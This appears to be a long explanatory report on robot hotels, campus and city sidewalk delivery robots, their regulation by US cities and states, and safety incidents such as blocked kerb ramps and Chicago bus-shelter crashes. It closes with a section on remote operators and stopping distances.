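Technology still handles much of the reception work, but the robots have less to do. Traveller's *Tokyo's robot hotel, Japan* describes an android at the Ginza branch that welcomes guests and tells them to check in at a kiosk. At a branch in Asakusa, holograms of samurai, ninjas and dinosaurs greet guests at a reception desk with no staff. Holograms can't carry anything, but they avoid the risk of a robot getting stuck in a corridor. Over 80% of the Asakusa branch's guests come from abroad, so a robot that could check in only domestic guests would be of little use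 there.

The chain has also restored a way for guests to reach staff. In Osaka, a small robot called RoBoHoN, which replaced Churi, stands on the counter beside a touch screen with a "Talk with hotel staff" option. Selecting it brings a member of staff at any hour, according to Live Japan. Some rooms also have a RoBoHoN, but these rooms are a separate type, so guests who want to sleep undisturbed can book a room without one.

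Replacing Churi introduced at least one new risk. Kodama cites a report that a malicious guest could tamper with Tapia, a room robot at the branch near Tokyo Disney Resort, to watch and listen to other guests remotely. A room assistant therefore also needs a limit on who can use its camera and microphone, and the next guest cannot easily check who has access.

Kodama reports that seven people ran the 100 rooms at that branch alongside 140 robots of nine types, and that ten people ran 200 rooms at the branch near Haneda Airport. Each employee did nearly everything, from serving guests to accounts, room pricing and helping the robots. These small teams don't prove that the robots saved labour, because Kodama gives no comparable staffing figures for an ordinary hotel, and check-in terminals save reception time with or without a robot beside them. Kodama also doubts that so few people could cope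 if many robots failed at once.

Mark reports that managers have claimed the robots could eventually cut labour costs by 75%, but that people still tidy the bedrooms, deal with mishaps, water the plants and remove cobwebs. Besides its robots, the chain offers rooms designed with partner brands. In April 2026 it opened its 56th, themed on spicy cod roe, and extended its own world record for such rooms, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *Henn na Hotel Certified by Guinness World Records* (2026).

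A planned hotel in China will test the original idea again. Pudu Robotics, a Chinese robot maker, and a state tourism company intend to open a 44-room hotel near Shenzhen in 2027, with robots for check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security (Abdullahi, 2026, *World's First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027*). Each task will have its own type of robot. In a demonstration, a luggage robot that can carry 300 kg took the lift by itself (Toohey, 2026, *A Shenzhen hotel plans to use a fully robotic staff*), so it already has a wider range than the carriers in Sasebo had. Panduro reports that a central AI system will run the hotel. That system will have to work out what a guest wants and find a machine that can do it, or a person if none can, as the clerk does for a corridor delivery robot.

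## University campuses as the first areas for sidewalk delivery robots

A sidewalk delivery robot is a wheeled box that does much the same job outdoors as a delivery robot does in a hotel corridor. Staff load it with food, it drives to an address at walking pace, and the customer unlocks the lid with a phone. In the United States, these robots first became common on university campuses. The robot company Avride called campuses "almost ideal environments" for automating deliveries, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Startup Avride Partners With Grubhub to Roll out Food Delivery Robots* (2025).

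### What a campus provides

| Feature of a campus | Difficulty it reduces |
|---|---|
| One landowner | Getting permission from many owners and agencies |
| Wide paths | Passing people without blocking them |
| Little motor traffic, moving slowly | Crossing roads |
| Short trips | Battery range, cold food and the area to map |
| Dense, repeated demand | Robots standing idle |
| Meal-plan payment | Signing up customers and taking payment |
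| Users who see the robots daily | Confusion on the paths and at the door |

A single landowner can also alter the site to suit the robots. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) found that robots at Northern Arizona University often got in cyclists' way near bicycle parking, and suggested moving the delivery points to other entrances. A university can do that by itself, but in a city the pavement, the bicycle rack and the doorway may have three different owners.

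NAU's robots travelled at 4 mph (6.4 km/h), so a 1 km trip took a little over nine minutes without delays. Demand was also easy to find because the university required first-year students living on campus to buy a meal plan. According to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), students at many universities can spend meal-plan money on robot deliveries through Grubhub, an ordering company. Axios also reports that Ohio State University's 125 robots typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, or 12 each.

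The main drawback is that the customers go home for the holidays.

### Starship's campus services, 2019 to 2026

Starship Technologies, an Estonian-American company, began delivering at George Mason University in Virginia in early 2019. It started at Northern Arizona University that March with 30 robots, and by spring 2022 it was on 18 campuses. In August 2024 its campus services reached 1.5 million students, according to Robotics and Automation News (2024). It eventually expanded to 67 campuses, according to Axios.

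Starship no longer runs these services. On 4 June 2026, it announced that it would close all its US campus operations and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States (Starship Technologies, 2026).

Starship gave commercial reasons for the closure. It estimated that its campus robots had only about seven months' work a year. Valentin Naidja, who is in charge of revenue, compared 15 deliveries per robot per day all year (about 5,500 a year) with 12 or 13 a day for six or seven months (roughly 2,500). The closure is therefore poor evidence that the robots had failed on campuses, and many universities quickly looked for replacements.

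Avride had robots on four campuses the previous year and took on 21 that Starship had served. One was George Mason, where the new robots started work in August, according to *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University's Fairfax campus* (Woolsey, 2026). Another company, Robot.com, announced ten more campuses in *Robot.com and Grubhub Expand Autonomous Delivery to 10 New Campuses* (2026). Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, however, expects to have no robot deliveries until summer 2027 and blames Starship's "abrupt exit" in *An Update on Starship Food Delivery Robots*.

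Avride's robots are much larger than Starship's. A dining official at Bowling Green State University in Ohio told Axios that Avride's should be safer because they use the same technology as the company's robotaxis in Texas. This argument is weak, because a good record on roads wouldn't show how a robot behaves among pedestrians, and a larger robot takes up more of the path.

### Pedestrians who swerve

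The most detailed evidence on how campus robots affect people comes from NAU, where Gehrke and colleagues filmed ten busy sites over five days in autumn 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of video for moments when a robot and a person crossed the same spot within about five seconds of each other, and left out people who approached a robot on purpose. For each encounter they measured the post-encroachment time,

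*PET* = *t*₂ − *t*₁

where *t*₁ is the moment the first of the two leaves the spot and *t*₂ is the moment the second arrives. They classed a gap of up to 1.5 seconds as a dangerous conflict, a gap of up to 3 seconds as a moderate conflict, and anything longer as a normal interaction.

The study found 201 interactions, 169 of them with pedestrians. The pedestrian swerved in 105 of the 169 (62%), stopped, slowed down or sped up in eight, and did nothing in the other 56.

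Thirty-eight of the pedestrian interactions counted as dangerous, and in 12 of these the gap was zero. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?* describes those 12 as collisions. But there may have been fewer, because according to Gehrke and colleagues, a gap of zero could also mean that part of the person's body was directly above the robot, which was less than two feet (60 cm) tall.

"Dangerous" is also a strong word for some of the others. The researchers concede that their thresholds, which come partly from a study of cyclists and turning vehicles in Montreal, are somewhat arbitrary. A robot moving at 4 mph covers 2.7 metres in 1.5 seconds, and people on a busy path often pass that close behind one another without trouble.

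If each site supplied a similar amount of video, the average counts at the ten sites imply that robots passed the cameras about 3,000 times. On that estimate, about one pass in 15 led to an interaction, and about one in 75 led to a dangerous conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

Crossing paths seem to have caused more conflicts than crowds did. The busiest site had about 975 pedestrians an hour on a path 19 feet (5.8 metres) wide, but only 11 interactions between pedestrians and robots, two of them dangerous. A site where three other paths joined had 244 pedestrians an hour and a slightly wider path, but 55 interactions, 14 of them dangerous. That site also had more than twice as many robots, which explains part of the difference. The researchers' final statistical model includes neither path width nor the number of junctions, so the evidence for those two factors is only descriptive. In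 the model, conflicts were more severe when the robot reached the point of conflict before the pedestrian, and less severe when the two met head-on, probably because the pedestrian could see the robot coming.

In an April 2022 survey of 522 people at Northern Arizona University, 71% said they had changed their path because of a robot. As pedestrians, 61% were comfortable sharing paths with the robots and 12% were uncomfortable. Cyclists who gave an opinion were more evenly divided, with 28% comfortable and 32% uncomfortable.

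Respondents who ordered robot deliveries at least twice a month were more comfortable with a video of a pedestrian dodging a robot about a second before they would have collided. They may have learned how the robots move, or people who dislike the robots may not order from them. Ninety-six percent of respondents were between 18 and 24, an age when most people can easily step aside.

### The blocked kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

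On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing Forbes Avenue in a power wheelchair while a Starship robot sat on the kerb ramp on the far side. Ackerman wrote, in an account republished by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, that the robot didn't move as the walk signal was ending. Girma (2020) quotes Ackerman as saying that she squeezed over the kerb beside the ramp "in a panic", afraid of staying in the four-lane street.

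Starship had started testing about 25 robots in the area that month. The university paused the tests less than two hours after Ackerman described the incident on Twitter. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), a Starship spokesman apologised and said the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, but the map was wrong at that intersection. Starship corrected the map and began reviewing the other intersections. When testing resumed, people supervised the robots, which had new routes that left extra space at crossings, according to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*. The service opened in January 2020.

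A mapping error is a plausible explanation for a robot waiting in the wrong place, and even a small error is enough to block a wheelchair. A robot 40 cm wide waiting in the middle of a ramp 1.2 metres wide leaves 40 cm on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair to pass.

But correcting the map at crossings would not have prevented every complaint. On the same day, another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, couldn't get past a robot in the middle of a sidewalk. A third, Alisa Grishman, described being stuck behind a robot on a kerb ramp for three traffic light cycles (Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*). Girma, who uses a guide dog, wrote about a robot that stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there.

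Standing still works well as a safe state at NAU because nearly everyone there can walk around a stationary robot. But a robot that stops on a curb ramp endangers a wheelchair user in the road by blocking their way onto the sidewalk.

Before issuing a permit, Pittsburgh made Starship meet a local accessibility group because the city was concerned about wheelchair users and blind people. Asking a wheelchair user to try each crossing while a robot waited there might have revealed that the robots' map was wrong at one intersection, which a meeting was unlikely to do.

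### From campus to city

Forbes Avenue runs through the university district, but it is a city street with four lanes of traffic, so a "campus" service may not have all the advantages in the table.

In Chicago, a campus service led directly to a city programme. Starship ran a pilot at the University of Illinois Chicago. Kenneth Meyer, a city commissioner, told Grocery Dive that after more than a year the university asked the city about extending it into the surrounding neighbourhood. The city council then approved a wider pilot that other companies could join. The campus pilot had given officials a working example, but Meyer didn't want robots all over the city at once, and he named access for disabled people as a leading concern.

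By spring 2022 the company Kiwibot had robots on ten campuses. It also ran pilots in Detroit, Pittsburgh, San Jose and Miami-Dade County. Amanda Howell of the University of Oregon and other researchers studied these city pilots and concluded that sidewalk robots were not ready for permanent programmes. Howell told Grocery Dive that streets were much more complicated than the closed environments where some of the robots had been tested.

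A city has more kinds of unexpected event than a campus. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that hesitated at a police cordon in September 2022, then drove under the tape into a crime scene. Passers-by may not help a robot in difficulty. When Yu and colleagues staged a stuck robot in public places, most people at first walked past and paid it little attention.

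Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, recorded 101 trips by a small robot on a campus in Stockholm. The robot moved more slowly and less regularly where paths were crowded, narrow or uneven. A person was driving it for safety, so the results don't show how well its software would have handled these paths.

*Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong and Simoni, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Jennings and Figliozzi for the claim that robots spend 30% of their transit time waiting for pedestrians. Tong and Simoni describe the 2019 paper as a review of regulations and technical capabilities with a model of truck-and-robot deliveries, and Gehrke and colleagues describe it similarly. Neither description mentions field measurements, so the 30% may well be an assumption in the model. If the figure were accurate, the nine-minute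 trip at NAU would take about 13 minutes.

Buildings and restaurants also vary more in a city. Grubhub's *The Product Dish* (2025) describes the company's first robot service outside a campus, launched with Avride in Jersey City in October 2025. Grubhub lists different types of merchant, residential building and kerb among the new difficulties. It dealt with them partly by recreating some of a campus's advantages. The robots served a single restaurant location, where staff had tablets for loading and dispatching them, and the companies tested the whole process for nearly four weeks before launch. A human courier took the order if the address was unsuitable or no robot was free.

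Starship's results in Finland are better evidence that robots can work outside campuses. According to Food On Demand's *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations*, the company says it makes about one in five of the country's grocery deliveries, with more than 800 robots. However, these figures don't show how many people had to step off the pavement to let a robot pass.

Success on a campus shows that a robot can make thousands of short trips among people who are mostly young, able to step aside and used to seeing it. The results might also apply to a quiet residential street, but perhaps not to a four-lane road beside a university. A city could check by comparing its pavement widths, pedestrian numbers and the space at each kerb ramp with those at sites where the robots already work. It would need separate evidence for nights and bad weather, since the NAU researchers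 filmed only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on clear days.

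## City permits and state laws for sidewalk delivery robots

In the United States, city permits and state laws set conditions for sidewalk delivery robots, which many of them call personal delivery devices (PDDs). Like an operational design domain (ODD), these conditions limit how fast the robots can go, how much they can weigh and where they can operate.

### San Francisco, Los Angeles and Pennsylvania

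San Francisco's rules are among the strictest. *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, a part of the city's Public Works Code in force since January 2018, allows companies to test robots but not to run an ordinary delivery service. A robot may not exceed 3 mph (4.8 km/h), about walking pace, and a person must stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of it. Companies may test only in districts zoned for production, design and repair, and must avoid streets the city has identified as having many injuries. The sidewalk must have an effective width of six feet (1.8 metres) or enough room for both the robot and disabled people's paths of travel.

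San Francisco allows three robots per permit and nine in total. The San Francisco Public Works permit page, *Autonomous Delivery Devices*, repeats these caps and the 30-foot rule, so the city does not appear to have relaxed them.

Pennsylvania allows robots up to 32 inches (81 cm) wide. On a six-foot (183 cm) sidewalk, a robot that wide would leave 40 inches (102 cm) for everyone else if it kept to the edge. In the middle, it would leave 20 inches (51 cm) on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair.

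Los Angeles allows commercial deliveries by robot. The city transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (LADOT, 2021) limits robots to 100 lb (45 kg) and to 5 mph (8 km/h) on sidewalks. A company can base up to 75 robots in each of three neighbourhoods, and can add up to three more neighbourhoods that score low on the city's equity index. Companies must renew their permits every year, and the city can change the terms at any time, so a current permit may differ from the 2021 rules.

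Pennsylvania passed its law in 2020. *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, from the state's transport department, lists limits of 550 lb (250 kg) without cargo and 12 mph (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas. A robot at those limits would have about 32 times as much kinetic energy as one at the Los Angeles limits.

| Place | Top speed on sidewalks | Maximum weight | Supervision | Limits on places |
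|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 3 mph | None stated | A person within 30 feet | Certain industrial zones; width or access test |
| Los Angeles (2021) | 5 mph | 100 lb | Training for any remote operators | No stopping at kerb ramps, corners or bus stops; city can add zones |
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph | 550 lb, empty | A person within 30 feet for 180 days, then remote monitoring | Pedestrian areas, road shoulders and some roads |
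| West Virginia | 12 mph | None in the operating rules | An operator monitoring or controlling the robot | Sidewalks, crosswalks and roads; towns may not restrict zones |

The speed limits greatly affect stopping distances. A robot that takes half a second to respond and then slows at 2 m/s² would stop in about 1.1 metres from 3 mph, 2.4 metres from 5 mph and 9.9 metres from 12 mph.

Companies may run their robots below the legal speed limit. Avride's robots in Philadelphia travel at up to 5 mph, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A robot in Miami can reach 11 mph, according to Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*.

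Pennsylvania's 180 days of close supervision may not take place where the robot will later work. PennDOT's list from October 2025 shows Avride in the remote-monitoring phase in Philadelphia only seven weeks after the state authorised it there. The state had authorised Avride in State College, a university town, in January 2025, so the time there apparently counted towards Philadelphia. If so, a robot could complete its close supervision on a campus and then start work in a large city without being closely supervised there.

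### Which limits a robot can enforce

Manufacturers can build some of these rules into the robot. Its software can cap its speed, and its designers set its weight, width and lights. The software can also keep it inside a geofence if its positioning is accurate enough to distinguish the sidewalk from the road.

Los Angeles has made geofences easier to update. It publishes parking boundaries and special operating zones through the Mobility Data Specification, a shared format that lets companies' software read a city's rules directly. The city can use these zones to deal with problems such as too many robots in one neighbourhood.

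Other rules, such as yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic signals, require the robot to recognise the pedestrian or signal first. None of the four sets of rules in the table defines yielding precisely. In most of the campus encounters that Gehrke and colleagues filmed, the pedestrian swerved, and it is unclear whether a robot that makes someone swerve has yielded.

The Los Angeles rule on stopping is also hard to turn into software. LADOT bans robots from "dwelling" at corners, crosswalks and kerb ramps, and defines dwelling as being inactive or idling for up to an hour. The definition has no minimum time, so read literally, the rule bans a robot from waiting even a few seconds at the corner for a walk signal. The robot could wait further back, but then it would need longer to cross. A limit of, say, ten seconds on a kerb ramp would be easier to program and to check.

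Only the company can meet the remaining requirements. In Los Angeles it must carry at least $1 million of liability insurance, report collisions and provide a 24-hour contact for emergency removals. It must also put a raised-letter and Braille sign on every robot so that blind people can identify the robot when they complain. If a robot breaks down or is parked incorrectly, the company has two hours to fix the problem after the city notifies it. That is a long time if the robot is on a kerb ramp, though it may be reasonable if the robot is at the edge of a wide sidewalk.

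### Snow, crowds and glass

The rules cover where robots can go and how fast much better than the conditions they can operate in. None of the four restricts robots in snow or rain, limits how many pedestrians can be on a sidewalk where they operate, or requires a test of whether they can detect glass. ISO's checklist for self-driving vehicles includes weather, light and surface conditions, but the main environmental requirement in San Francisco and Los Angeles is that robots have lights.

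These omissions matter in practice. Popular Science describes videos of one robot spinning its wheels in snow and another under flood water in Los Angeles. In Pittsburgh, cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees stopped Kiwibot's robots during a 2021 pilot, although the state had authorised them to use those sidewalks. The robots made 972 simulated deliveries but only four to customers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

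Legislators have some reason to leave such conditions out. A speed limit can apply to every robot, whereas the depth of snow a robot can handle depends on its wheels, weight and motors. An authority could instead require each company to state the conditions its robots can handle, then enforce those limits. The American standard for warehouse robots already requires manufacturers to document a specified operating environment.

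The braking rules are similarly vague. Virginia and West Virginia require brakes that bring the robot to a "controlled stop" but set no maximum stopping distance. Such a limit would regulate speed and braking together, so a robot with better brakes could safely travel faster.

Many of the limits were based on the robots that companies wanted to sell rather than on the sidewalks the robots would use. At least 23 states had laws on delivery robots by the end of 2022. Georgia allowed robots to weigh up to 500 lb and travel at up to 4 mph, while New Hampshire set the limits at 80 lb and 10 mph. Carl Hansen, head of government relations at the robot company Coco, told Smart Cities Dive that the differences often depended on which company had led the campaign for a bill. Starship campaigned for laws that suited its small robot, and Amazon and FedEx later sought laws that suited theirs.

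One clause of the West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* defines hazardous materials by citing "RSA 259:40", the form New Hampshire uses for its own statutes. West Virginia's drafters apparently copied the clause from New Hampshire without changing the reference.

### When state law overrides a city

State law can prevent a city from making its own rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. West Virginia bars local authorities from regulating delivery robots in ways inconsistent with the state's rules, including by "restricting the hours or zones of operation". A town there probably couldn't ban robots from a narrow sidewalk outside a school at the end of the school day, even with evidence that they blocked children's way.

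Virginia gives cities more control over delivery robots than Pennsylvania does. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, last amended in 2020, robots may use any sidewalk in the state at up to 10 mph. Where there is no usable sidewalk, they may use the side of a road with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. A locality may not ban them from those roads, but it may add safety requirements. In Pennsylvania, only PennDOT, the state transportation department, can grant an authorisation, suspend it or attach conditions to it.

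Companies have a reasonable argument for uniform rules, since a robot might cross a city boundary during a single delivery and a small manufacturer can't easily build a different model for every town. Separate rules in hundreds of cities would be harder to deal with than differences between states, and Ritukar Vijay, chief executive of the robot company Ottonomy, told Smart Cities Dive that getting all the states to agree would be "a nightmare".

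The features that most affect a sidewalk robot are local. A state can sensibly standardise brakes, lights, identification numbers and crash reports, but it knows much less than a city about which kerb ramps are narrow or which bus stops get crowded. A state law that pre-empts city rules on hours and zones therefore stops the authority that knows a street best from setting those limits there.

State laws also vary in how they provide for injuries. Virginia and West Virginia require operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance for all their robots combined, while Los Angeles requires at least $1 million for a single accident. In 2022 Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas vetoed a delivery-robot bill, partly because it was unclear about the minimum liability provisions and who was responsible for enforcement.

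### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's permit programme grew out of a campus pilot at the University of Illinois Chicago. Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced it in 2022, in an ordinance that licensed companies to deliver food from local restaurants and shops (City of Chicago, 2022). The city said it wanted to learn whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

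Coco received its Chicago licence in November 2024, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. It started in two neighbourhoods west of the city centre that December. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025 in 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Their permits require the companies to report injuries involving their robots. City officials review monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026).

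Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, started a petition after his family had to step out of a robot's way. He asked the city to pause the pilot until it had released its findings on safety and accessibility, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By March 2026, about 3,700 people had signed. In December 2025, the city added a category for robot complaints to 311, its non-emergency service line.

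Early in 2026 the companies sought to expand across the 1st Ward, but the ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, refused. In a survey of residents, 83.7% of those who answered strongly disagreed with the expansion. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't measure opinion in the whole ward. In West Virginia, a local authority that tried to exclude robots from a district in this way would probably be breaking state law.

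### Two bus shelters in three days

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter about two miles away. Nobody reported an injury in either crash, and both companies accepted responsibility for the repairs.

The most detailed explanation is in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article republished by a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at once, and that normally the others would catch a failure in one. According to a summary in AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users*, the sensors had failed to detect the glass, which doesn't mean they had broken.

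Backup sensors help much less when the same condition can make them all fail. If three independent sensors each missed one obstacle in 100, all three would miss only one in a million. But a camera and a laser can both miss clean glass. If all three sensors rely on light, the chance that they all fail near a clean glass shelter could be close to the chance that one does.

Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, pointed out that winter dirt and snow make glass easier to detect, while rain can wash the glass clean. A robot could therefore pass a shelter safely for months and crash into it after a rainstorm. Kumar's laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass because sound bounces off it. Avride's robots in Philadelphia already combine ultrasonic sensors with cameras and lidar.

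Coco's crash had a different cause. Hansen said that dim light had made the shelter's glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to go through the shelter to get around one of its posts. Coco then told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training.

Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. This limit is sensible, but it works only if the robot recognises the shelter or has it on its map. It might not help with a glass door or a restaurant's glass windbreak. A permit could require a company to test its robots against clean glass in several kinds of light, much as the warehouse standard requires tests with a black cylinder.

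### Injuries, a cluster and an expansion

Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner near his apartment one morning, stumbled over a delivery robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. He needed stitches and was seeking legal action. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a republished Chicago Tribune article, describes a 33-year-old man who tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus in autumn 2025 and also needed stitches. Serve said the man had walked away with no visible marks, but that it later processed a claim for him. The two reports may describe the same accident.

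A flag makes a low robot easier to see from a distance, but on a blind corner it can put a thin pole at face height for someone who falls. A 5 mph top speed doesn't prevent that injury, which could happen even if the robot is stationary.

On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighbourhood filmed several Coco robots crowding a sidewalk. Coco apologised and said a "deployment error" had made them change route simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that the video went viral in early September.

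Every robot in that cluster could have been within its own limits on speed, weight and area. A fleet cap might not have helped either, because a fleet capped at 75 robots could spread across a neighbourhood or have ten on one block. San Francisco's code lets officials set a minimum distance between robots and limit how many may be tested in the same area at once. A company that tracks all its robots could enforce a similar limit centrally.

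The robots also record the people around them. In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026).

In December 2026 Serve expanded the pilot to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

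### Miami-Dade's proposal and Toronto's ban

Miami-Dade County in Florida tried to set limits on delivery robots that were already on its streets. *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (Miami Today, 2026) reports that a committee approved the rules in October 2026. They included speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where robots could operate, according to *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026). A final vote was expected on 17 November, according to *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (Hits 97.3, 2026).

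The plan then stalled because regulating the robots would cost more than the fees would raise, which the county's code prohibits, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026). This is a serious obstacle because somebody has to inspect robots, answer complaints and check the companies' reports. In Los Angeles, a company with 225 robots would pay a $20,000 annual fee, or about $89 per robot, which wouldn't pay for much inspection.

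Toronto banned delivery robots from all its sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, CBS News reports. A ban is easy to write and leaves little room for argument about what counts as yielding, but it also prevents the city from finding out whether a small, slow robot could work well on its widest sidewalks.

### Cars, wheelchairs and who bears the risk

Kashani argues that robots make cities safer because each robot delivery replaces a car trip. A car is far heavier and faster than a sidewalk robot and can easily kill a pedestrian. Serve and Coco say their robots in Chicago can't exceed 5 mph and slow down near people. If robots replaced many car trips, they could prevent more serious injuries than they caused, even if people occasionally tripped over them.

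The argument assumes that each robot replaces a car, but some of the meals might otherwise have travelled by bicycle, and some customers might have walked to the restaurant or cooked. The companies also drive support vehicles at least occasionally, since both sent teams to clean up after the shelter crashes. To test the argument, a city would need to know what customers would have done without the robots.

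Disabled people have a different objection, which would still apply if total injuries fell. A robot moves part of a delivery's risk and inconvenience from the road to the sidewalk, where it may affect people who didn't order anything. Someone in a wheelchair may be unable to leave the kerb to get around the robot, as Emily Ackerman's experience in Pittsburgh showed. Obstruction was the most common complaint on Robertson's petition, and some responses mentioned people who use walkers and crutches.

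Both arguments can be right, since robots might reduce road injuries across a city and still make a wheelchair user's journey impossible. A city that wants both safer roads and accessible sidewalks should therefore make a clear path a condition of the permit, rather than weigh blocked ramps against avoided car trips. San Francisco's width rule and the Los Angeles stopping rule are attempts to do this, but neither guarantees a clear path on its own.

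### What the public data can show

Cities collect more information than they publish. San Francisco requires monthly data on collisions, complaints, malfunctions and tampering. Los Angeles requires the route and duration of every delivery and descriptions of collisions, but it treats data about individual robots as confidential and exempts it from public-records requests. A city could publish the number of collisions, injuries and miles travelled each month and still protect customers' addresses, which there are good reasons to do.

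According to the Tribune, the companies logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in Chicago in 2025 and reported only "a handful" of safety incidents. If a handful means five, that is about one incident per 6,000 miles. But some of the incidents in the city's records happened to the robots themselves. One was recovered from a canal, and three were flipped over, two of them while stationary.

By 8 December 2025, more than 350 people had submitted incident reports through Robertson's petition, or about one for every 85 miles. These reports are unverified, several could describe the same robot, and many concern obstruction rather than collisions. The large gap between the two figures shows mainly that companies and residents were counting different things.

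The known injuries are also too few to give a useful rate. One injury needing stitches in 30,000 miles would be about 33 per million miles, but the 95% confidence interval for a single event runs from about 1 to 190 per million miles, assuming nobody else was hurt. Coco said it had driven a million miles before its first collision "with a structure like this", but that statement covers several cities and doesn't address collisions with people.

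Public incident databases mostly reflect what journalists cover. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for each of the Chicago shelter crashes, each with one news report attached. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. The explanation beneath it wrongly describes the delivery robots as humanoid, so the entry is useful as a lead but isn't a reliable record.

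Chicago could soon have much better safety data. If its roughly 100 robots each travelled 10 miles a day, they would cover the total distance for 2025 in a month. The city could publish injuries per million miles, with separate counts for pedestrians and cyclists. Miles are a poor measure of obstruction, though, because a robot blocking a kerb ramp is stationary. The city could instead use the companies' location records to count the minutes that robots spend stopped on ramps and at bus stops.

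## Remote human operators behind robots described as autonomous

Companies often describe robots as autonomous when a person elsewhere is steering them or waiting to help. In one of the Chicago bus-shelter crashes, a remote operator had decided to take Coco's robot through the shelter. CBS News reports that human "pilots" can help guide Coco's robots using five always-on cameras, while Serve's robots routinely drive themselves.

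### Steering, assisting and monitoring

A teleoperator steers the robot, while someone giving remote assistance might only tell it whether it may go around a parked van. Someone doing remote monitoring does even less, only watching for trouble. The same operator may do all three jobs within an hour.

*Attune* (2026), a paper about a tool for studying operators' attention, describes two ways to monitor robots: watching camera feeds for long periods or waiting for an alert. Waiting for alerts lets one person look after more robots, but it works only if the robot detects its own problem. Nothing would have triggered an alert before Serve's robot in Chicago hit the shelter, because its sensors had missed the glass. A person watching the video might have recognised the shelter, but few people stay attentive through hours of uneventful driving.

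Serve has used a robot's location to decide when a person watches it. When the company introduced Level 4 autonomy (self-driving within set limits) in parts of Los Angeles, Kashani said that the robots' remote video switched off inside the approved zones, according to All Global News' *Serve Robotics*. Serve still keeps trained supervisors available to step in, BTW Media reports.

### One call for help

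Suppose a sidewalk robot reaches a construction fence and its software can't find a wide enough path. The robot stops and sends an operator an alert with live video and its position. The operator sees a gap on the left and marks a route through it. The robot checks the route with its own sensors and drives through, and the operator closes the call. If this takes 30 seconds, the robot blocks the sidewalk for that long, but a slow connection does no other harm because the robot is standing still while it waits.

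Delay is much more dangerous when the operator is steering. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes another quarter to return. At 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s, the robot covers 1.1 metres in that half-second. Leaving out the safety margin, the stopping formula for warehouse robots still applies, but the response time now includes the operator's reaction:

*d* = *v*(*t*ₗ + *t*ₚ) + *v*²/(2*a*)

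where *t*ₗ is the delay in the connection, *t*ₚ is the person's reaction time and *a* is the deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and braking at 2 m/s². The last column uses the half-second response from the earlier comparison of speed limits.

| Speed | Distance covered during the connection delay | Stopping distance, remote operator | Stopping distance, robot's own sensors |
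|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mph | 0.7 m | 2.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 5 mph | 1.1 m | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 11 mph | 2.5 m | 13.4 m | 8.5 m |

At 5 mph, a remote operator couldn't stop the robot in time to avoid hitting a child who stepped out three metres ahead, but the robot could stop itself in time using its own sensors. A remotely steered robot therefore still needs automatic collision protection. To stop within 2.4 metres by remote control alone, the robot would have to travel at about 2.9 mph or less.

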